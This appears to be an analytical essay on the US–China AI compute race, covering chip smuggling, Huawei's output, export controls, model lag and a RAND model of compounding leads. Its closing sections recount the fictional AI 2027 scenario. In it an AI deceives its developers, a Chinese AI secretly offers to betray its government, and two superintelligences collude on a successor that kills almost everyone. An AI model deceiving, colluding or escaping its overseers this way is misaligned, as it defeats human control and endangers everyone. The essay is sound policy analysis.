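Some of the evidence is in public trade data. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears as an import from Taiwan in China's statistics and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Many of these servers could be ordinary ones, which are legal to sell. But those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000–450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server,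 and the average rose sharply in 2026.

Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in these statistics for 2026. At Dean's forecast price of $20,000 per H100e, this would buy 550,000 H100e, or about 340,000 if Chinese buyers pay 60% extra. The trade figures are strong evidence that AI servers reach China through other countries, but weaker evidence of how many, because the category mixes different kinds of servers. The figure of 1.5 gigawatts relies on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

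Estimates of chip smuggling have risen sharply. In 2025, RAND wrote that even the highest estimates typically involved tens of thousands of chips. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The AI Futures Project puts the annual budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security at only $200 million, and argues that a few hundred million dollars more for enforcement could decide the AI race. That seems optimistic now that smuggling is so large and profitable, but the attempt would cost relatively little.

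### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), it makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each is slower, so it produces about 4% as much compute in total. An analysis cited by Anthropic gives the same figure for 2026 and 2% for 2027, because Huawei's output is growing more slowly than Nvidia's.

Much of the compute in Huawei's existing chips came from Taiwan. According to RAND, TSMC made about 3 million processors for a Chinese company that was secretly acting for Huawei. These were enough to make AI chips with the computing power of about 1 million H100 equivalents, far more than any estimate of smuggling at the time. Chinese companies also heard about the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory months ahead and stockpiled enough of the memory to last several years.

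Once these supplies run out, Huawei will depend on SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the United States has worked since 2018 to keep them out of China. SMIC's older methods produce slower chips, and more of them are defective. Kok and her colleagues report that by late November 2026, SMIC was running at 98% of its capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

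Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. RAND estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. According to the AI Futures Project, a large Huawei system that matched Nvidia's best server needed about twice as much silicon and twice as much memory, even though its wafers came from Taiwan and its memory from South Korea. A system built with Chinese parts could need even more of both.

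Huawei's Horinger data center shows the same weakness at full scale. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that it can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers. That is between a quarter and a third of the power of Colossus 2, but Horinger has only about 7% as much computing capacity. It therefore gets roughly a quarter as much computing capacity from each megawatt. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate this inefficiency more easily than the United States could. But it can't get the extra chips as easily, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

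### How far behind are the models?

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, persuaded many people that the controls had failed. Early reports put its training cost at $6 million. The AI Futures Project cites later analysis putting the real cost closer to $1.6 billion.

A few million dollars is a plausible price for renting chips for one final training run, while $1.6 billion is closer to what it costs to own and run all of a company's hardware. The larger figure is the one to compare with the roughly $5 billion OpenAI budgeted for research compute in 2024. R1 was still impressively cheap, but comparable American models were probably better for their price. DeepSeek had also bought many of its chips before the rules closed the A800 and H800 loophole, so R1 is weak evidence of what a lab can do under controls that work.

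RAND predicted in May 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones within the year. They have come close but have not clearly matched them. Brookings finds that the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more", and Anthropic puts the gap at several months at least. Epoch AI gives the most precise of these estimates, 6–7 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but it measured only cyber capabilities.

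It may also miss some of what Chinese labs can do. For example, if a lab left material about cyberattacks out of its training data to prevent misuse, a test of cyber skills would make the lab look further behind than it is in other fields.

Comparisons of released models can also mislead because both sides hold some models back. Anthropic says Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models private, so open-weight models may understate what China has. But in April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The true lag could therefore be longer or shorter than the lag between publicly released models.

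Judging by compute alone, a Chinese lab should be further behind. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. A five- to tenfold advantage implies a lag of 9–13 months at today's pace. Astral Codex Ten is more pessimistic about China, equating a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

Distillation and the smuggled and rented chips probably explain part of the difference. RAND adds that export controls affect a single training run less than they affect a whole industry. It compares chips to a factory's production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but not many products or large quantities of any. Similarly, a Chinese lab can devote enough chips to one important model, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. That leaves China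 with fewer chips for other labs, for experiments and for serving customers.

RAND describes AI systems as "virtual employees" and argues that the country with more compute can employ more of them in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. So a Chinese lab could be six months behind in model quality but able to run only a fraction as many copies.

### What Chinese companies say

Chinese executives say the shortage is real. On an earnings call the day before the November rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned that reduced access to advanced chips could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centers. These statements are more credible than most because companies don't like giving investors bad news.

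Anthropic quotes an executive at another large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". Anthropic says that the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who may be hoping to influence American policy. Executives could have a similar motive to exaggerate the shortage, since doing so might persuade Washington to let them buy more chips.

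The shortage affects some companies more than others. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centers. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from these larger rivals. Ho thinks new Chinese models will arrive much more slowly, and that the effect will worsen in early 2027.

### How a fivefold gap could become a lag of 3–6 months

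In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States has five times as much compute as China, but China stays only 3–6 months behind through 2028. The gap can stay this small because each country's chips are split among separate AI projects, which compete using their own chips.

The forecast starts with China holding 15% of the world's compute. From 2026, the Chinese government gathers about two thirds of this into a single national project, which ends up with 10% of the world's total. American compute remains divided among several companies, and the largest project has 15–20% of the world's total. The United States therefore has five times as much compute as China, but its largest project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese one. In the forecast, China also steals algorithms and weights, but it never fully closes the gap.

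The next table applies the formula for shared algorithms, with effective compute growing ninefold a year, to this forecast and to some alternatives.

| Case | Chinese project's share of world compute | US leader's share | Compute ratio | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on its own | 1% | 15–20% | 15–20 | 15–16 |
| China pools two thirds of a 15% share | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 | 2–4 |
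| China pools two thirds of a 10% share | 6.7% | 15–20% | 2.3–3 | 4–6 |
| The same, but two US labs hold 84% between them | 6.7% | 42% | 6.3 | 10 |

The 3–6 month forecast is slightly longer than the lag the formula gives for the Project's own figures, which allows for some secrets reaching China late. The forecast fits Epoch AI's newer estimate of China's share even better. Pooling is by far the most important assumption, because going from 1% to 10% of the world's compute cuts a Chinese project's lag by more than a year, more than abolishing the export controls would under any of the estimates above.

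Chinese companies had not visibly begun pooling their chips by late 2026. Ho expects them to fight fiercely over the chips they have, and a start-up renting chips from its competitors falls far short of a national project. The Chinese government might act quickly if an American company built a superintelligence, but it could seize only the chips inside China, not the 30% that Chinese companies use overseas. The United States could also press the host countries to cut off Chinese users. American labs may pool their chips too. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing as they do in Epoch AI's illustration, China would be almost a year behind even after pooling.

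Some critics of the forecast think China's large supply of researchers could make up for its lack of chips. The AI Futures Project replies that even a thousandfold increase in research talent would speed up progress only about 25-fold, so an advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". This seems too dismissive, because on a smooth curve through the same estimate, four times the talent would almost double the speed of research. The Project also gives a better reply, that algorithms leak in both directions, so China couldn't keep much of the benefit to itself.

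### Do the controls help China make its own chips?

Critics argue that the controls sacrifice a lasting advantage for a temporary one. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, most would rather do so than struggle with Huawei's. According to Wang, Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. If the controls force these customers to buy from Chinese suppliers, those suppliers get more money to build factories and more users to help fix their software.

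Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the latest restrictions hurt in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, warned that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. The United States would then have lost both the sales and the ability to cut China off. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, says the lesson for China is that it can't depend on the goodwill of American executives.

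Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched the Made in China 2025 plan and a national chip investment fund years earlier. Astral Codex Ten argues that China has consistently used access to foreign technology to learn how to replace it, and would use American chips while it developed its own. Beijing's decision to hold up the H200s supports this view, because refusing American chips when it can get them shows that it is already committed to self-sufficiency and that selling it more is unlikely to change its policy.

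Astral Codex Ten considers a subtler version of the criticism, in which chips are only China's fifth national priority but would become its first if the American lead grew too large. It calls this "too 4D chess", because the United States would have to keep its lead small now to have a larger one later. But the argument isn't absurd, since the November rule does seem to have made domestic chips more urgent. Kok and her colleagues report that what companies once saw as a back-up plan has become a priority.

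More urgency may not produce many more chips, though, at least for some years. SMIC is already nearly at full capacity and has customers waiting, so it needs better machines, rather than more demand, to raise its output. The controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to deny it those machines. Restricting chip exports therefore gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, but the equipment controls make it harder to supply them.

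Some also argue that scarcity forces Chinese labs to invent more efficient algorithms. Astral Codex Ten answers that researchers in both countries are already trying as hard as they can, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones once the chips are counted properly. Anthropic adds that finding better algorithms takes compute too. Even if scarcity led to a great discovery in China, American labs could probably copy it and run it on more chips.

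Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls remains mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them strictly and extends them to more equipment and components.

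If these estimates are right, the case for the controls depends on when superintelligence arrives. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027–2028, when China would still be short of chips whatever it did now. It accepts that if the crucial period came in the 2030s, China would be in a strong position, with its own chip industry and far more electricity. In that case, a policy that gained a few months in 2027 but brought Chinese self-sufficiency forward by several years would look like a mistake. There is little evidence that the controls have sped up self-sufficiency that much, but Chinese companies have had only a few weeks to respond to the November rule.

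## Would a superintelligent leader pull further ahead?

A superintelligent AI could earn its owner a fortune to spend on chips. A lead in software would then turn into a growing lead in hardware, and a rival that began with a tenth of the leader's chips might end up with a hundredth. The chip rental market already shows the first stages of this process. But chip factories limit how fast the lead can grow, and even a rival with a hundredth of the leader's chips could be very dangerous.

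### From better AI to more chips

Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and it was soon renting chips that SpaceX could have used for its own models. Dean expected such growth to continue on a larger scale. In the April 2025 forecast, the leading company's revenue grows from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, and its yearly spending on compute grows from $6 billion to $100 billion. But to earn that much, the leader has to sell access to its AI, and rivals can then train their own models on the outputs. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading American company, OpenBrain, keeps its best model private and sells a less capable version that is ten times cheaper.

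A superintelligence could also design better chips, but Dean expects this to have only a small effect by the end of 2027. In this forecast, the average new chip then has 2.4 times as much computing power per unit of area as an H100, compared with 2.2 times without the AIs' help. The effect is larger for a specialised inference chip that the leader designs for itself. That chip costs $600,000 and has the capacity of 100 H100s, which is $6,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with an average of $15,000 that year.

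The leader's AI might also get more work out of existing chips, but a developer that already achieves 40% utilization could raise its output at most 2.5-fold this way. Rivals with good enough AI can make the same gain. In *AI 2027*, China's national project, DeepCent, has to train on a mixture of inferior chips, which is slow and prone to failure. A model stolen from OpenBrain fixes most of the problems in about a month.

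### RAND's model of a lead that compounds

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, examines when such feedback would make a lead permanent. It models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any work people can. Nobody has measured the model's most important numbers, so its results describe what could happen under given assumptions.

The model tracks three gaps between the two economies: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests, but the gaps also reinforce each other. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Both raise income, some of which is spent on hardware.

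If AI that is already ahead also improves faster, because it does better AI research, the lead always compounds in this model. Otherwise the outcome depends on whether the feedback is stronger than the fading. With plentiful hardware, the lead compounds if

*learning × adoption > fading of the technology lead × fading of the deployment lead*

Learning is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and adoption is how strongly better AI increases its use. With scarce hardware, the leader can't use its AI more widely until it has more chips. If investment responds quickly to income, the condition becomes

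*learning × reinvestment > fading of the technology lead × (fading of the hardware lead − reinvestment)*

Reinvestment is how much extra income adds to the leader's hardware advantage. Sytsma calls this second loop a "hardware moat" because the shortage that slows the leader also keeps the poorer follower from getting hardware.

One of Sytsma's illustrative cases sets learning at 0.2, adoption at 0.4 and reinvestment at 0.05. Each lead fades at a rate of 0.15 a year, which would halve it in under five years. With plentiful hardware, the lead compounds because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is more than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the lead fades because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. A chip shortage protects the follower in this case because it stops the leader from making full use of its better AI.

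The protection fails if reinvestment rises above about 0.064, which on Sytsma's scale means spending roughly 6% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. In late 2025, the world was spending about 0.4% of its GDP on cloud infrastructure. Sytsma compares the top of the scale, 10%, to a wartime mobilization. A government that believed it was racing for superintelligence might spend enough to exceed the 6% threshold.

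### How likely is a runaway lead?

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The lead faded in about a fifth of runs. In the rest, the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 30% richer than the follower.

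These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The number that determines whether a technology lead reinforces itself could fall anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5, so it should have been positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. A positive value guarantees that the lead compounds, and 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap had one. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without a positive value, only 82, or about 5%, reached that gap, and the lead faded in more than half.

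If the leader's algorithms keep leaking, the 5% figure is more relevant. Sytsma's upper limit of 0.5 assumes that AI makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the speed-up stays exclusive to the leader. If the leaks are complete and continual, none of the speed-up stays exclusive, and the technology lead no longer produces a further lead in this way.

But the leaks may not continue. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that they would become much rarer once AIs do all the research, because no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could work inside a company of AIs. The reader also expects the leader to become much harder to hack as its AI improves. Both claims seem plausible for later discoveries, but they don't help a leader whose superintelligence has already leaked.

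Even in the runaway cases, the leader pulls ahead slowly compared with a software intelligence explosion. A newsletter summary of the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach the hundredfold gap when AI progress speeds up further AI progress, and 14.5 years when it doesn't. The fastest runs took about three years.

A follower might use the time to interrupt the leader's self-reinforcing AI progress. Sytsma tests a strong package of measures that slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, starting when the leader is five times as rich as the follower. The package prevents 93% of the hundredfold gaps that arise without self-reinforcing AI progress, but only 12% of those that arise with it. A real follower would need some control over the leader's chip supply. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan because TSMC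 still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

The study measures income, and Sytsma leaves open whether income would bring military or political power. The study also omits alliances and assumes that AI does what its owners want.

### When a constant lag becomes a growing gap

A follower can fall further behind economically even if its lag in time stays the same, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers growth that keeps accelerating once AI can do all human work. Suppose the follower's economy grows along the same path as the leader's, one year later. If economies double once a year, the leader is twice as rich as the follower. If they later double every three months, the leader is 16 times as rich, though the lag is still one year.

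The grant-maker Coefficient Giving estimates that, in its central scenario, such a lag would leave average incomes in poor countries that adopt AI late at about a fifth of what they would have been without it.

Forethought considers only economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. The reader quoted above thinks that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start, but only if nobody attacks it or cuts off its trade. A leader that depends on chips made in Taiwan can't assume that its trade will continue.

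### What factories allow

The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and extra money can't make it grow much faster at short notice. By the estimates Sytsma uses, a new chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to complete and a data center 1.25 to 5.5 years. Converting existing production lines helps for a while, but there will be much less left to convert if AI chips take as much as 40% of TSMC's most advanced lines by 2027, as Dean thought they might.

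A superintelligence might speed up construction. In *AI 2027*, AIs direct factory workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of 2028 the new factories are producing a million robots a month. In that scenario, the robot economy would take about a year to double on its own, and somewhat less with help from the human economy. The stock of AI chips doubled in under eight months in 2025. If these guesses are right, robots wouldn't make the stock of chips grow much faster than it does now, at least at first.

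In the short run, the leader can therefore pull further ahead mainly by taking a larger share of the chips that factories make. Dean expects the leading company's share of the world's AI compute to rise from 5–10% in early 2025 to 15–20% by the end of 2027. The forecast has been roughly right so far. Dean expected a share of about 9% around the end of 2025, and OpenAI had 10–15%.

A rising share doesn't necessarily widen the gap between the leader and its closest rivals. Dean's forecast, which takes OpenAI as the leader for the sake of illustration, has most of the others growing too:

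| Developer | Share of world compute, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | OpenAI's compute ÷ this developer's, 2024 | The same, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | | |
| Google's AI lab | 6% | 16% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2% | 12% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| China's AI developers | 2–3% | 12% | 1.7–2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Meta's AI lab | 4% | 6% | 1.3 | 3.3 |

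OpenAI's share quadruples, but in 2027 its advantage over every developer except Meta is still less than twofold. The big developers gain mostly at the expense of smaller companies and of uses such as recommendation systems. A small AI company would fall far behind. China's developers wouldn't if, as Dean expects, they combine their chips and move them from other work to advanced AI.

A leader with 20% of the world's compute could increase its compute only fivefold, even if it took every other chip on Earth. If its software improved a thousandfold while it acquired those chips, they would account for only a small part of its growing lead.

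So far, more money and more chips have not produced a lasting lead in capability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Chinese models stayed close to American ones even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese companies. This evidence comes from a time when people still did most AI research, so it may not apply to a leader whose AIs improve themselves.

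### Superintelligence on fewer chips

Better algorithms can also shrink a model without making it less capable. In Dean's forecast, distillation helps shrink the leader's best model from 10 trillion weights in the first half of 2027 to 5 trillion in the third quarter and 2 trillion in the fourth. Over the same year, the model improves from the level of a median human researcher to a vastly superhuman level. The sizes are guesses, and no company has shown that a superintelligence could be that small.

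If the guesses are right, the minimum cost of running a superintelligence becomes very low. At half a byte per weight, a model with 10 trillion weights needs 27 of Nvidia's B200 chips just to hold it in memory. A model with 2 trillion weights fits on six, with a little room for the copies' working records. At Dean's price of $50,000 each, the six cost $300,000.

If a method for making the AI model five times smaller leaks, it helps both sides equally, so a leader with ten times as many chips as its rival can still run ten times as many copies. But the rival can now run several times as many copies as before, and each one is more capable.

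A much poorer rival, with a hundredth of the copies in Dean's forecast, would have 6,000 superintelligences running at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would produce as many words as 300,000 people. Running them would take about 9,000 B200s, which cost roughly $450 million. Their computing capacity is about 2% of what smugglers have reportedly brought into China, even on a low estimate of the smuggled total.

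### What could a rival with a hundredth of the copies do?

Some tasks depend on how strong a rival is compared with the leader. For others, it only has to be good enough.

| Task | What success depends on | Prospects for a rival with a hundredth of the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a dangerous virus | Enough skill, and a laboratory | Can do it, somewhat later than the leader |
| Breaking into a neglected computer system | Enough skill | Can do it until someone repairs the system |
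| Breaking into a system that the leader's AI defends | Skill and effort compared with the leader's | Would usually fail |
| Outbidding the leader for chips | Money compared with the leader's | Would fail |
| Winning a war | Forces compared with the leader's | Would probably lose |
| Deterring an attack | Enough weapons that survive it | Depends on whether the leader can disable them |

Where skill is enough, having fewer copies mainly causes delay. Suppose a project takes 60,000 days of work by one copy, and any number of copies can share it. The leader's 600,000 copies would finish in under two and a half hours, and the rival's 6,000 would finish in ten days. More than 8,000 people would have to work for a year without sleep to do the same amount of thinking. A rival that can do this in ten days is formidable for most purposes.

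*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives North Korea as a worrying example. It cites an American assessment that the country has a national biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. Aschenbrenner suspects that the main constraint is its small number of top scientists. Stolen model weights and a few thousand chips could remove that constraint. North Korea would still need laboratories, materials and time for experiments, and extra copies of an AI don't make a virus grow much faster.

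Many of these tasks become contests if the leader has time to respond. The leader could repair a neglected system before the rival finds it, or develop a vaccine before a virus spreads. It could do the thinking a hundred times as fast, but it would still have to manufacture the vaccine and persuade people to take it. Having more copies therefore helps the leader more against hacking, where software can deliver the defence, than against a biological attack.

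The leader's extra copies should matter most in direct conflict, and Aschenbrenner argues that even a short lead in superintelligence would decide the outcome. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. It destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31, although the two armies were similar in size. Aschenbrenner thinks that a superintelligence could compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If the intelligence explosion were very fast, a few months might be enough. Superintelligence might even let the leader find an enemy's nuclear submarines and shoot down its missiles.

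A rival with leaked weights has the same technology as the leader but fewer copies, so the Gulf War, in which armies of similar size had different technology, is a poor guide to what happens after a leak. Aschenbrenner mentions that an attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers to defeat an entrenched army. If anything similar held for AIs, a leader with ten times as many copies as its rival could win, but one with twice as many couldn't count on it.

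*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, but not over one whose AI is only slightly behind. If so, catching up most of the way would protect a rival nearly as well as catching up fully. Gundlach and colleagues expect small developers' models to approach the best ones, and conclude that governments need to rethink their AI strategies.

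### The weaker AI in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* imagines what a weaker superintelligence might get from a stronger one. It is fiction written by forecasters, so it can illustrate an argument but is not evidence for it.

In August 2027, DeepCent has 10% of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. (A footnote gives OpenBrain alone 100 million H100e, which must be a slip, since Dean expects the whole world to have that many at the end of the year.) DeepCent is two months behind, and its AIs speed up its research 10-fold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. The story then splits into two endings.

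In one ending, OpenBrain discovers that its AI has been deceiving it and loses its lead by going back to a safer, less capable model. But the American government has merged the other large American projects into OpenBrain, which now has half the world's compute and five times as much as DeepCent. Within about two months of drawing level, OpenBrain is ahead again, with a research multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. Its cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow Chinese progress by 40%.

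In the AI 2027 scenario, the United States and China both have superintelligence by July 2028, and the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its own government. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, the Chinese AI is "less capable and has less compute", so the United States can make a favourable deal. The American AI gets most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. For an extra few percent, the Chinese AI would let the Americans replace China's government. To enforce the agreement, the two AIs jointly design a successor and chips that can run only that successor.

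In the other ending, OpenBrain never slows down. It has twice as much compute as its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when the scenario last gives figures. OpenBrain's AI becomes "wildly superintelligent" by mid-2028, while DeepCent's was only mildly superhuman at the start of that year. Even so, the two AIs have a joint successor that pursues the weaker AI's goals as well as the stronger one's.

In the scenario, the stronger side gets more, but there is no explanation of why it gives up anything. One reason may be that war would destroy some of what both sides want. Suppose the leader has a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of everything the two sides want, and the winner takes the rest. By fighting, the leader can expect 95% of the remaining 90%, or 85.5% of the original total, and the rival can expect 4.5%. Any deal that gives the rival between 4.5% and 14.5% is better for both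 than war.

If the war would instead destroy 40%, the leader could expect only 57% from fighting, so it should accept any deal that leaves the rival with less than 43%. The rival's chance of winning hasn't changed, but it can demand about three times as much because the most it could get depends on the damage it can do, while its relative strength determines the least it would accept. A rival with few chips might therefore get a surprisingly good deal if it could credibly threaten great destruction and both sides could trust the agreement.

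Much of the Chinese AI's power to do damage comes from the nuclear weapons, new missiles and drones, and robot industry that China has by 2028. A private company with the same AI and the same number of chips would have none of these, and the leader's government could use the police to stop it. The scenario also doesn't include a very large gap in compute. A fivefold advantage in compute gives OpenBrain only 1.3 times DeepCent's research multiplier in early 2028, and a hundredfold advantage might leave DeepCent with much less to bargain with.

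A rival that expects to lose can become dangerous before the leader has won. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that a country about to get superintelligence three months too late has a strong incentive to do something drastic, such as bombing the leader's data centers. In the best case, both sides see this coming and negotiate early. Bombing data centers would require only ordinary missiles, so a shortage of AI chips would do little to prevent it.

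A deal between two superintelligences may not help anyone else. In the ending where OpenBrain never slows down, the AIs present their joint successor as a peace agreement between America and China. The successor serves neither country and kills almost everyone in 2030.
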